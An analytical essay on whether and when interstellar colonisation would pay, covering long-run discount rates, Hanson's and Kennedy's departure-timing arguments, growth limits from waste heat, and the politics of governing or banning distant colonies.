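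The return looks much worse for sponsors as poor as we are. The energy for one 500-tonne launch would cost us about $7 trillion. At 3 per cent a year, investors would need to receive about $190,000 trillion after 340 years, well over a thousand times what the whole world produces in a year. It is hard to imagine an economy of our size paying that for information of any kind. The energy ratio makes sense only for a civilisation rich enough that the launch is a small expense, and even then the mission must compete with rapid growth at home.

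### Who would hold the shares

Ceyssens, Driesen and colleagues (2011), in *Organizing and financing interstellar space projects*, reach the opposite conclusion from Shulman. They assume a cost of $1 trillion for a basic probe and $20 trillion for a modest colony ship, and a world economy that levels off at perhaps two to five times its present size. Even if capital cost only 1 per cent a year, a project that paid out after 1,000 years would have to return 20,959 times the investment to break even. They consider direct commercial funding unlikely. They also doubt that fares would help much, since preparing the voyage would take at least a few centuries, and only a handful of wealthy risk-takers would pay that far ahead.

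The energy ratio of 2 × 10¹³ is almost a billion times larger than the figure the pessimists regard as hopeless, so the two sides disagree far more about what a colony could earn than about interest. Ceyssens and colleagues picture a settlement that may take centuries to establish itself, can send home only signals until then, and has nothing obvious to trade afterwards. Shulman pictures machines that fill a star system and use all of its energy. If such machines are impossible, or much slower than he supposes, the pessimists are probably right.

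Investors who can sell their stake do not have to wait for the return themselves, so a long wait need not deter them. Some evidence that people will pay for very distant returns comes from housing in Britain and Singapore, where buyers get a home either outright, as a freehold, or on a lease that commonly runs from 99 to 999 years. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of otherwise similar homes. A 100-year lease sold for 10 to 15 per cent less than a freehold, and a lease of 125 to 150 years for 5 to 8 per cent less. The difference is what buyers pay now for the rent a home will earn after the lease runs out, which hardly any of them will live to collect.

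With a discount rate of 6.5 per cent and rents growing by 2 per cent a year, the gap for a 100-year lease would be only about 1 per cent. The actual prices imply that buyers discount payments more than a century away at less than 2.6 per cent. At 2.6 per cent, the break-even delay in the energy example is nearly 1,200 years.

Shares in a starship would be a much stranger asset than a house, which gives its owner somewhere to live in the meantime under a lease that courts enforce. In the example above, a probe sends nothing home for some 340 years, so its shares would have value only as long as each holder expected to find another buyer. Krugman thought interstellar trade hardly conceivable without very extensive futures markets, for much the same reason. Housing prices also can't show how people value returns from the slowest ships, which would take well over 700 years to arrive, because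 leases longer than that sell for the same price as freeholds.

Ceyssens and colleagues propose waiting before the launch while a long-term fund grows. They assume that the fund earns 1.7 per cent above inflation, the Nobel Foundation's average return over 110 years. If the major space agencies paid in a tenth of their budgets, about $3 billion a year, the fund would hold $1 trillion after 110 years and enough for the colony ship after about 280. A charity that put in $300 million a year would need 245 years to reach $1 trillion. Interest would help pay for the voyage, and because contributors would not expect their money back, the fund could send a ship even if the voyage never made a profit.

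### Rates that nobody can know

All these sums use a single discount rate for centuries, though nobody knows what capital will earn in the year 2500. The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that this uncertainty makes distant returns more valuable, because one should average the discount factors and not the rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1 per cent for ever or 5 per cent for ever, with equal chances. At the average rate of 3 per cent, a dollar due in 1,000 years is worth about 10⁻¹³ of a dollar today. At 1 per cent it is worth 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and at 5 per cent almost nothing, so the average of the two values is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than 200 million times the value at 3 per cent. As the horizon lengthens, the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one. In the energy example, this raises the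 break-even delay from about 1,000 years to about 3,000.

Shulman relies on this result when he considers war and expropriation. If investors have a one-in-ten chance of keeping their property and otherwise lose everything, M falls tenfold, but the break-even delay shortens by only 77 years at 3 per cent. A constant yearly risk with no end would shorten it far more.

Uncertainty about interest rates helps only for the part of the wait in which the rate is unknown. If investors can be sure of earning 3 per cent for the next century, any later return loses 95 per cent of its value before the discount rate starts to decline. Weitzman also noted that if low rates can last for centuries but eventually return to normal, the result holds for those centuries but not for later millennia, when the slowest ships would arrive.

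The economist Christian Gollier raised a more basic objection, that one can equally well ask how much the launch money would have grown to by the time the mission paid out. In the example, it would have grown 22,000-fold in one future and 5 × 10²¹-fold in the other, and the larger number dominates the average. On this test, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate. A mission that returned 2 × 10¹³ times its cost after 1,000 years would easily pass Weitzman's test but fail Gollier's by a factor of more than 100 million.

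Gollier and Weitzman settled the matter together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They weight each possible future by how much an extra dollar would matter to the people living in it. With those weights, the two tests give the same answer, and the discount rate falls towards its lowest possible value, as Weitzman had said. Their proof assumes that whatever rate emerges is permanent.

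Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, estimated how large the effect might be. At a fixed 6 per cent, a dollar due in 1,000 years is worth 9 × 10⁻²⁷ of a dollar today. If the rate is uncertain, with an average of 6 per cent and only about one chance in 200 of falling below 1 per cent, the dollar is worth six cents. On those terms, even a ship travelling at a thousandth of lightspeed would be very profitable. But the model describes a planner who gives every generation equal weight and greatly fears futures in which capital earns little and everyone is poor, and a private shareholder has no obvious reason to think the same way. Weitzman called the model a kind of fable and warned that results this strong would not hold in a more realistic one.

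People also differ in their patience, which has a similar effect. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate how much each should be willing to pay to avoid a tonne of carbon emissions. The average was about $30, but the figure for someone with average preferences was about $5. A patient minority accounts for most of the difference. A starship depends even more on such people, since they could pay for it without persuading anyone else. Shulman suggests that they may come to own more of the economy, because patient investors' wealth grows faster than that of impatient ones, and longer lives would make patience easier.

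### Insurance against extinction

A colony might be worth having even if it never sent anything home, because it could outlive the civilisation that founded it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, bases the case for expansion largely on this. He imagines small probes carrying genomes, embryos, scientific archives and manufacturing instructions. He argues that once civilisations have self-sustaining industry in space, sending such probes is so cheap and useful that not all of them would refuse. A 10-kilogram probe at a hundredth of lightspeed has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, worth about $600,000 at five cents a kilowatt-hour. At a tenth of lightspeed, the energy would cost a hundred times as much. These figures exclude the brakes and the launcher, and nobody knows whether a 10-kilogram machine could rebuild an industry from an asteroid.

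The market interest rate is a poor guide to the value of this insurance because the sponsors never collect on it. Its value to them depends on how much they care about whoever is alive later. Weitzman quotes the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less merely because they are later. A sponsor who agrees with Ramsey might accept a wait of thousands of years.

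Shulman argues, however, that for some time to come, isolated bases in Antarctica or under the sea would be cheaper than space colonies and protect people better. A base on Earth could be ready within years and would not need to bring a whole industry with it. But it could not protect anyone from a disaster that destroyed the planet or an enemy that hunted down survivors, so the case for a distant colony depends on how likely those dangers are compared with plagues, wars and famines.

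Insurance is also a reason to settle a few stars rather than a whole galaxy. If each of five settlements has a one-in-ten chance of dying out in some period, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. A sixth settlement can remove only part of that small risk. Borisenko also lists spreading risk as a motive for expansion, but expects expansion to stop once it brings no further economic return, with between 1 and 99 per cent of habitable planets inhabited, a range that excludes very little. Ivliev's probes could spread further than their makers needed, because each successful one would build two or three more from local material, and there might be a million to a billion of them within a few million years.

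Every star eventually dies, and no base on a planet can protect against that. Corbet cites Gertz's argument that a civilisation could not migrate away from its dying star and would try to survive beside it. Corbet also notes that some white dwarfs, the small remnants of stars like the Sun, may keep planets habitable for a long time. A civilisation that did leave would need only one new star.

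## When leaving beats staying

A mission can repay its cost and still be a poor investment if the same money would have grown faster at home. The break-even delay already includes this opportunity cost at today's interest rates. But a civilisation that could build self-replicating probes could first use the same machines in its own planetary system, where they might multiply much faster than money grows now. Shulman, on Reflective Disequilibrium, suggests that a robotic economy with plenty of untapped minerals and energy could double its capital in months.

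Suppose the home economy doubles every year. The discount rate is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and a mission that returns 2 × 10¹³ times its cost breaks even only if the return arrives within ln(2 × 10¹³)/0.69 ≈ 44 years. The sponsors of a ship sent to Proxima at a tenth of lightspeed would wait nearly 47 years for its first signal, so they would lose money even if the machines could fill the whole system the moment they landed.

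A civilization whose capital doubles every year would do better to reinvest than to launch, because the resources for one launch today will be enough for about a thousand launches in ten years. A ship's cargo earns nothing in flight, so a civilization gives up the least by launching when capital at home earns little.

At that rate of growth, such a time would come quickly. The 500-tonne launch takes about as much energy as humanity uses in a year. An economy of our size that doubled its energy use every year would need the Sun's entire output after about 44 years, before a ship launched at the start could report back. Very fast growth would therefore be a reason to delay the launch for only a few decades.

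### Hanson's departure rule

In "Burning the Cosmic Commons", Hanson works out when a colony should stop building and start launching. The colony can reinvest its output or spend it on probes, and a probe is worth less the later it leaves, perhaps because someone else may take its target star first. Suppose capital grows at 5 per cent a year and a probe loses 3 per cent of its value for each year of delay. Resources that would build 100 probes now will build 105 next year, which are worth about as much as 102 launched today, so the colony should wait. If growth falls to 2 per cent, next year's 102 probes are worth only about 99 launched today, and the colony should already have launched.

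A colony should reinvest everything while its growth rate is above the discount rate, and launch probes when the two are equal. Hanson expects growth to fall because a colony uses its best resources first, such as asteroids with a good mix of elements and plenty of starlight. If the discount rate changes slowly, almost all the probes leave at about the same time.

Settlers at the edge of a settlement wave must move on as fast as they can sustain. If each light year of travel destroys the same fraction of the surviving probes, doubling the fleet always adds the same distance to its range. The settlers should therefore stay as long as another year of growth would add more distance than the average year so far. This is always the case while the percentage growth rate is rising, so they never leave until that rate has begun to fall. The colony may still be growing fast at that point.

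Hanson also applies this to the first departure and concludes that settlers should not leave the Solar System "in earnest" until economic growth slows here. Growth has tended to accelerate over history, so that trend would have to reverse first.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The first settlers must behave roughly like those at the edge of a wave, either because they happen to have the same preferences or because they want their descendants to stay in front. All colonies have the same technology, which never improves, and they care only about the average result, not risk. Whoever lands first keeps the star. Hanson acknowledges that technological change and aversion to risk matter most at the start of the process, which is where this result applies. A civilisation that feared a catastrophe at home might send a few ships early as insurance without contradicting the conclusion,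 which only covers expansion "in earnest". Improving technology, on the other hand, is usually a reason to wait longer.

### Waiting for a faster ship

A faster ship that leaves later may overtake one that leaves today. If every generation expects this, nobody leaves. Kennedy (2006) called this problem the incentive trap in *Interstellar Travel*. He showed that if progress is steady, there is a best date to leave, the one that gives the shortest total time spent waiting and traveling.

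His example is Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a ship that leaves immediately travels at 150 kilometres a second and takes 12,000 years, and the speed available to later ships doubles every century. A traveller who waits t years therefore arrives after t + 12,000/2^(t/100) years.

| Wait before launch | Speed | Voyage | Years from now to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
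| None | 0.0005c | 12,000 years | 12,000 |
| 300 years | 0.004c | 1,500 years | 1,800 |
| 635 years | 0.04c | 145 years | 780 |
| 690 years | 0.06c | 100 years | 790 |
| 900 years | 0.26c | 23 years | 920 |

The third row is the best choice, in Kennedy's words, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). At the start, one more year of waiting shortens the voyage by 83 years. After 635 years, it shortens the voyage by only one year, and from then on each year of waiting saves less than a year of travel. At any distance, the best time to leave is when the voyage would take about 1.44 times as long as speeds take to double. The departure date could matter a great deal to rival groups of settlers, and Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, treats it as a significant risk factor for them.

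Sandberg gives a simpler test for two particular ships. Over a distance L, it is worth waiting d years for a ship of speed v₂ instead of leaving now at v₁ if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

A trip to Proxima takes 42.4 years at 0.1c and 21.2 years at 0.2c, a difference of about 21 years. Sponsors who expect the faster engine within 21 years should wait for it. For a star 100 light years away, they could wait up to 500 years.

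Sandberg also shows that a group can sometimes finish a long trip sooner by first collecting resources nearby. In his example, one group uses 80 per cent of a solar system's resources to travel 200 light years at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group that can manage only 0.55c would take 361 years to go directly. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a much faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40. This assumes that the group can use each new star almost at once. If the machines need decades to build up, the advantage over such a distance could disappear.

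Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, repeated the wait calculation with much faster progress. Top speeds grew by 4.72 per cent a year, doubling every 15 years, between a steam locomotive of 1804, which ran at about 1 metre a second, and Voyager 1, which was travelling at 17 kilometres a second in 2015. At that rate, waiting gains nothing once the voyage takes less than about 22 years. Because speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, Heller also ran the calculation with growth in the ship's energy instead. On that version, a mission to Alpha Centauri should leave as soon as ships can reach 19.6 per cent of lightspeed. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny sails with lasers, aims for 20 per cent. On Heller's trend, sponsors with a ship that could travel to Proxima at 0.1c should wait about 15 years for a faster one,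 which would arrive about 6 years sooner.

The trend towards faster craft is doubtful. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that nothing had supported it for forty years, because Voyager 1 should be dated to its launch in the 1970s, and neither aeroplanes nor craft leaving Earth have become much faster since. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue. If it doesn't, each year of waiting is a year lost, and Kennedy makes the same point about any change in the growth rate. The calculation also ignores the need to brake, so a sail that flies past its target counts as much as a ship that can stop and build.

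It leaves out cost as well, and falling costs can be a stronger reason to wait than rising speeds. The price of laser power halves about every 18 months, according to *The Economics of Interstellar Flight* (Lubin and Cohen, 2021). That is a fall of 37 per cent a year, far more than ordinary investments earn. But the benefit of waiting runs out once lasers make up only a small part of the total cost, because metals, concrete and glass do not get cheaper in the same way, and labour and land may get more expensive. In 2021 suitable laser amplifiers cost about a thousand times as much per watt as LED lighting. If the price kept halving at the same pace, the gap would close in about 15 years.

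For lasers to improve during the wait, someone also has to keep buying them. Lubin and Cohen point out that LEDs became cheap because people bought them in enormous numbers, and that no such market exists yet for the lasers a starship needs. Lasers or engines with no other use will hardly improve while everyone waits for them, so the wait calculation is most reliable for ships built from parts that other industries want.

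### What could slow growth at home

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the present amount at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases from human activity add about 2.7, so waste heat is negligible for now. But if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Even a tenfold cut in waste heat through better efficiency would delay this by only about 230 years. Solar power adds less heat because the sunlight would arrive anyway, but dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected, and the sunlight a planet receives is limited.

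*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 paper on the growth of energy use, defines the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The paper describes this as a hard physical limit, but it applies only to energy used on the planet. Industry in orbit can radiate its heat directly into space and keep growing until it uses all the Sun's light.

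The next table shows how soon steady growth from today's energy use would reach each limit. The first column of limits uses Balbi and Lingam's formula.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Waste heat warms the Earth by 12°C | Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth's surface | Energy use equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 years | 910 years | 3,060 years |
| 3% | 230 years | 300 years | 1,020 years |
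| Doubling every year | 10 years | 13 years | 44 years |

Rarer elements might run out first, but material for solar collectors probably wouldn't, since Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes it from a single planet, Mercury. If the best asteroids were mined first, growth would slow well before the last one was gone.

Growth may also end without reaching any physical limit. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that humanity's energy use has gone through distinct eras with breaks between them, rather than following a steady exponential curve, even at 1 per cent a year. It cites ten scenarios for the next thousand years by Haqq-Misra and colleagues. Growth continues in only four of them, while three settle at a constant level, two have collapsed, and one oscillates. A society that has stopped growing gives up little by launching, but it may no longer have the wealth or the desire to launch.

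*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that thermodynamics drives any long-lived technological civilisation to use more and more energy, whatever its culture. By simple extrapolation, it estimates that humanity would be using the energy output of the whole Galaxy by about the year 5600. The paper says that this estimate ignores relativity. Nobody could collect the energy in time, because even light takes far longer than that to cross the Galaxy.

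Expansion can't sustain exponential growth for long at any speed below that of light. A settlement wave spreading at a steady speed fills a volume that grows as the cube of its age, so after t years its resources grow at a yearly rate of about 3/t. That is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. Sponsors therefore couldn't rely on other stars to restore the growth they had lost at home, although each new star would still add a great deal of energy.

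The ageing of the Sun will give us a reason to leave, but only much later. A loss a billion years away is worth almost nothing today at any discount rate an investor would use, and a civilisation would have millions of years of warning, so it could wait until the danger was fairly close. But the Galaxy is old enough for many stars like the Sun to have died already, so any long-lived civilisations around them would have faced the choice long ago.

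### How long is too long

Someone who paid for a ship at 40 could hear from Proxima at 87 if it travelled at a tenth of lightspeed, but the collectors around the star would take centuries to build. *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019) argues that missions that take centuries to return data "would not be considered worth the investment". It distinguishes such probes from slow "Genesis" craft, which would bring life to barren planets and whose sponsors expect no return. A person who wants to see the result can therefore wait only a few decades, which is enough time for a scientific mission to the nearest stars and little else.

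An institution that held a fund and kept to its purpose might manage to wait a few centuries, but it would have more trouble following Kennedy's advice to wait 635 years. A reader of Centauri Dreams observed that deciding to put off a voyage until after one's death is equivalent to deciding to do nothing, because the people alive then will make their own choice. A growing fund partly solves this problem, since it at least leaves them the money to go.

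A lineage has no fixed deadline. Hanson finds that settlers in a steady wave would have infinite patience for any investment whose returns kept up with the wave, but would be in a hurry about everything else. A lineage that stayed at home could wait for another star to come closer. Another reader of Centauri Dreams cited an estimate that Gliese 710 will pass about 1.1 light years from the Sun, a quarter of the present distance to Proxima, in some 1.4 million years.

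All these delays are short compared with the age of the Galaxy. A civilisation that grew by 1 per cent a year until it used its star's whole output would have strong reason to leave about 3,000 years after reaching our stage. That is less than a millionth of the Galaxy's age, and well within the ten million years or so that the grabby-aliens model allows for a civilisation to start expanding. If growth at home were the only thing holding other civilisations back, the sky would be empty only if almost all of them had reached our stage within the last few thousand years.

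## Who would control the proceeds

A civilisation with the machines, the patience and a slowing economy could still send nothing if no one at home expected to collect the return. Shulman's estimate on Reflective Disequilibrium assumes that the sponsors own what the colony produces for centuries. He suggests that extraordinarily stable artificial intelligence might protect their property over such distances. Without something like it, whoever lives at the other star would keep the proceeds.

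### A colony that owes its founders nothing

A colony that merely trades with everyone at home is a public good, and how much this discourages sponsors depends on how concentrated wealth is. The mission in the earlier example returned 2 × 10¹³ times its cost after about 340 years. If, generously, all of that return reached the home system, someone who owned a thousandth of the home economy would get a thousandth of it. At 3 per cent, that person would gain by paying for the entire ship as long as the return arrived within about 790 years. One of a billion equal citizens would gain only if it arrived within about 330 years, so would lose by funding the ship alone.

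Even very rich people who would each gain by paying for a mission would rather somebody else paid, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In the simplest version, each person decides at random, with odds that make paying and not paying equally attractive. In a large group, the chance that nobody pays is then roughly the cost divided by one person's benefit. If each stands to gain a hundred times the cost, that chance is about 1 per cent. Free riding is therefore a weak obstacle to a mission with enormous returns and a few very rich beneficiaries, but a serious one if the returns are modest or widely spread.

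A government can solve the problem by taxing everyone, and Shulman thinks funding a colony would be quite beneficial for a large government. *The Political Economy*, an essay on very large space projects, also predicts that governments will supply much of the capital, because most private investors and lenders avoid large investments that can't be split up.

Governments can also leave the cost to their successors. Gottlieb (2022) describes the protection that colonies might offer against human extinction as a public good for the whole world and for later generations. People undervalue it because they discount the welfare of those generations, and each generation can leave the task to the next.

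Sponsors could avoid these difficulties by selling something at home. *Financing Starships*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, discusses Charlie Stross's novel *Neptune's Brood*, in which new colonies begin deep in debt and pay it off by founding further colonies. Hanson regards this as a Ponzi scheme. He also doubts that news, films and inventions sent home by laser could be worth much compared with the cost of a starship, at least in a civilisation that no longer innovates quickly. He expects most of the revenue to come from people in crowded, depleted star systems who will pay a lot to leave.

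Customers who travel on the ship pay before departure, like Shulman's passengers. If it is cheaper to transmit them as data to a receiver that the ship builds, they pay at about the time the ship arrives. Either way, they can pay at home, so the sponsors do not need to collect a debt from another star. But if customers are transmitted, the sponsors need the receiver to stay open to them, and whoever runs it could turn them away or charge them again.

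### Ruling from a distance

Sponsors who want a continuing income must be able to enforce payment. If a colony at Proxima stops paying, people at home will learn of it about four years later, and a ship sent at a tenth of lightspeed will take another 42 years to arrive. If the colony's industry doubles every five years, it will have grown more than 600-fold by then.

More distant colonies would be even harder to govern. In Nautilus, Torres, a writer on threats to human survival, considers a ship that left in 2018 for Gliese 581 d, a planet about 20 light years away. At a quarter of lightspeed, it would get there near the end of this century, and news of its safe arrival would reach Earth in about 2118. A reader of Overcoming Bias questioned whether sending a governor with a garrison would help, asking why the garrison would keep obeying orders when replacements and supplies were generations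 away.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, thinks the difficulty of governing distant settlements depends on the scale. He considers the delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System trivial. He argues that delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer, and that only delays of millennia or more would make government hopeless. The comparison with ancient empires understates the difficulty, because Roman orders took weeks or months to reach the farthest provinces, and an army could follow them.

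Ćirković also argues that the defenders of a star system would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supply and concentration of forces, and could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. He means this as a reason not to fear interstellar war, but it also gives sponsors reason not to expect to collect a debt by force.

Sponsors could instead threaten to cut off trade, but that works only while the colony still wants what they send and nobody else at home will supply it. Someone also has to carry out any punishment. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) makes this point about galaxies, where news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the neighbours. Punishing the aggressor would take resources that each neighbour would rather use to strengthen its own defences.

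### Harvesting without settling

A government that cannot rule a colony might choose not to found one. It could instead send machines that gather a star's energy and materials, ship them home, and cannot, or reliably will not, establish an independent society. The government would then decide how people used the resources, but shipping them would waste energy.

Suppose freight delivers a fraction e of the resources a colony could use on the spot, and the government expects a colony to use those resources as the government wishes with probability p. If a colony that used them otherwise would be worth nothing to the government, it does better by harvesting than by founding a colony whenever e is greater than p. At a delivery rate of 1 per cent, harvesting is better only if the government thinks the chance of a satisfactory colony is below 1 per cent. Slow freight would deliver far more, but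 the government would have to be willing to wait thousands of years.

Harvesting also requires great trust in the machines, which would have to work for centuries, copy themselves and control a large share of a star's output, with instructions from home that were at least four years old. A government able to build machines whose purposes never changed could probably fix a colony's purposes too, and would then have much less reason to avoid settlement. It might send copies of its own leaders to govern, or a constitution that nobody could amend. The copies would drift apart as their experiences differed, so the government would have to freeze their values as well. Colonists might then live for millennia under rules that no longer suited them, and every colony would share any flaw in those rules.

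Forethought proposes a less rigid arrangement. Every probe that left the Solar System would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI strong enough to overpower anyone in the colony. It would stop the colony from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on a vast scale or building weapons that could destroy the universe, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people in different star systems if they asked it to, so a colony could credibly promise to pay its sponsors.

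Forethought lists serious drawbacks. A bad code that was hard to change might last for ever, while one that was easy to change would invite tampering. If every nightwatchman had the same fault, every colony would be in danger at once, but varying the designs would make it likelier that one of them was flawed. The machine would probably also have to monitor every large factory. The people who proposed the machine would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that it would enforce only the narrow code.

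Somebody would also have to make sure that every probe left with a nightwatchman, and an authority able to do that could stop probes from leaving at all.

### Hanson's argument for expecting a ban

Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* explains why a government might use that power. Hanson traces the growth of government from foragers, who enforced norms within small bands, to farming societies, which enforced laws over larger areas, to the present, when many countries follow similar rules on many subjects. He thinks much stronger world government is likely over the coming centuries.

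Hanson then asks what people would want a world government to do. Many already want global limits on economic competition or population growth, and some fear that unchecked evolution will give our descendants values very different from ours. He expects artificial life to make natural selection much faster within a few centuries, so these problems would become more severe at about the time a world government was strong enough to manage them.

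Independent colonies would undo those solutions. A colony could let its population explode or its values drift, and its industries could outcompete those at home. Its existence would also lower the status of the central government's leaders. In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Hanson points out that settlers' descendants could even come back to compete with those who had stayed.

The government could allow colonies and try to control them. But colonists many light years away cannot wait for approval of every decision, and they cannot take part in government as equals without drastically slowing it down. A single group that escaped control and kept spreading could also defeat the policy, even if it succeeded everywhere else. This danger increases with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology. Hanson concludes that the government would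 be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

Such a ban would leave a civilisation weak if it ever met a grabby one. Hanson thinks this risk would do little to discourage a ban, because the meeting might be a billion years away and people could easily deny it would ever come. He also suggests that if any UFOs are alien craft, their makers must have kept such a ban for millions of years, though the rest of the argument does not depend on this speculation.

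A ban on departures is easier to enforce than rule over a colony because it operates at home. In the interview, Hanson says that a central power could deal with a rebellious colony around Neptune, since everything in the Solar System is within reach. A ban requires a single power, though. If a thousand independent states shared the Solar System and each had a 1 per cent chance of allowing a departure, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about one in 23,000. A government of the whole system is best placed to fund a colony for everyone's benefit, but it also has the most to lose from one.

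Hanson had already considered permanent bans in *Beware future filters* (2010). The paper discusses the "great filter", his name for everything that stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible from far away. More than 10²⁰ stars seem to have produced no such civilisation, so a star's chance of producing one must be below about one in 10²⁰. If even a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten (two of the twenty), still lies ahead of us, our chance of starting a visible wave of settlement is below 1 per cent. One possible reason is that we are more than 99 per cent likely to try to stop all expansion for ever, and to succeed.

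In a later post, Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, he names a stable and restrictive world government as the largest obstacle that remains. He sees four possible ends to our history:

- fairly free expeditions leave and settle the Galaxy
- a catastrophe prevents any new civilisation from arising in the half billion years that Earth can still support advanced life
- expeditions leave, but under permanent control from Earth
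- an entrenched world government stops them from leaving

He thinks the second is hard to bring about, since even a full-scale nuclear war would not be enough, and the third is unlikely because such control would be very difficult. That leaves free expansion and the ban as the main possibilities.

The forecast relies on extrapolating present trends towards larger and more intrusive government far into the future. In his post on the filter, Hanson says that better governance could lead to free expansion or to a permanent ban, depending on the values that directed it. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* considers what would happen if futarchy, his proposal for making decisions with the help of betting markets, became as common as cost accounting. More effective governance could then produce larger alliances or even a world government.

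### The security case against leaving

A government might also forbid settlement because it feared the settlers. Torres argues in Nautilus, inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely. New environments and technological changes to bodies and minds would split humanity into many species, whose cultures would understand each other less and less. A settlement that prepared to defend itself would alarm its neighbours, who would arm in turn, even if everyone wanted peace.

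On Earth, states keep the peace among their citizens, but Torres thinks no police force or court could act in time across light years. Deterrence might also fail, because victims might not know which of the many possible attackers to retaliate against, and a settlement that expected to be attacked eventually would have a reason to strike first.

Ćirković replies that much of this attributes the motives of biological humans to beings that would no longer have them. He argues that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, and that beings that design themselves and their offspring would abandon these traits. This is the weakest part of his reply, because selection requires only that some lineages leave more descendants than others. He relies on the same point a few pages later, when he argues that a mind devoted to making spaceships would leave more successors than one devoted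 to making paperclips.

His argument about the cost of war is stronger. Plunder would hardly be profitable, because travel is expensive, defenders have the advantage, and billions of stars would stay undefended even if settlers had taken 99 per cent of the Galaxy. People who wanted to spread a creed could do it with fewer resources by signal. He also considers Torres's idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

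Ćirković also objects to what the argument would justify. If diversity leads to war, he argues, a government should suppress it on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. He considers this the darkest part of the case for restraint, since attempts to impose uniformity have caused many of history's worst crimes. If other species exist, staying home would also leave the rest of the Galaxy to them, and would make humanity an easy target if they were as warlike as Torres expects settlers to be.

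A more recent version of the security case, in Stone's (2025) *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, is that accidents or attacks could destroy a whole galactic civilisation even if nobody wants a war. One possible cause is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at lightspeed and destroy everything in its path. If each of N independent settlements has a probability p of causing such a disaster in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as N grows. Stone concludes that such a disaster is almost inevitable without extremely widespread and effective government.

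Ćirković considers the decay of the vacuum pure speculation. He mentions a test from risk analysis, under which people may accept a man-made danger if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one. That natural danger is traditionally an asteroid impact that would wipe out humanity, with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ a year. The test may be reasonable for one planet, but a galaxy would need a far stricter one. If a billion settled systems each ran a risk of that size, and each disaster could destroy all of them, we should expect ten such disasters a year.

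The calculation applies only if such disasters are possible, because if p is exactly zero, the number of settlements makes no difference. One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* answered that settlers could defend themselves against most of the proposed disasters, such as runaway self-replicating probes, and that the others depend on shaky physics. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (Stone 2026) returned to possible solutions, which the first essay had left very open. A government that could not rule out the danger and had no nightwatchman it trusted might reasonably let nobody leave.

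### How long a ban would have to last

Nobody could clear a galaxy once it was full of colonists, so a ban on settlement has to succeed every time. For an even chance that nobody escaped over half a billion years, the risk of an escape would have to stay below about one in 7 million per century. If bans are to explain why we see no aliens, almost every civilisation able to expand would have to maintain one.

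States have chosen to stop expanding before. Readers of Overcoming Bias mentioned Imperial Rome, whose emperors feared that conquest would produce popular generals, and Ming China, which sent large fleets as far as East Africa and then ended the voyages. These cases support Hanson's claim that rulers will give up expansion to protect their position. But neither state could stop foreigners from expanding, and both policies lasted only a tiny fraction of the time that a ban on interstellar expansion would have to last.

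Another reader pointed out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, the country with the strictest controls on emigration. For a ban on leaving the Solar System to have an even chance of lasting half a billion years, escapes could average no more than one every 720 million years, a rate nearly a trillion times lower. Launching a self-sufficient colony is much harder than crossing a border, though, so far fewer people would be able to try.

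How many could try depends on the technology. Sending a 500-tonne payload at a tenth of lightspeed would take most of the energy humanity uses in a year, which would be hard to hide. But people who only want to get away don't need a return that beats the interest rate, so they could travel slowly. At the 90 kilometres a second of Tipler's probe, the same payload carries about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in two minutes, so it would be easier to launch secretly. However, the voyage to Proxima would take some 14,000 years, and a government that noticed the ship even a century after launch could catch it within about four months by sending a craft at a tenth of lightspeed. A ban would therefore have to include tracking every object that left the system.

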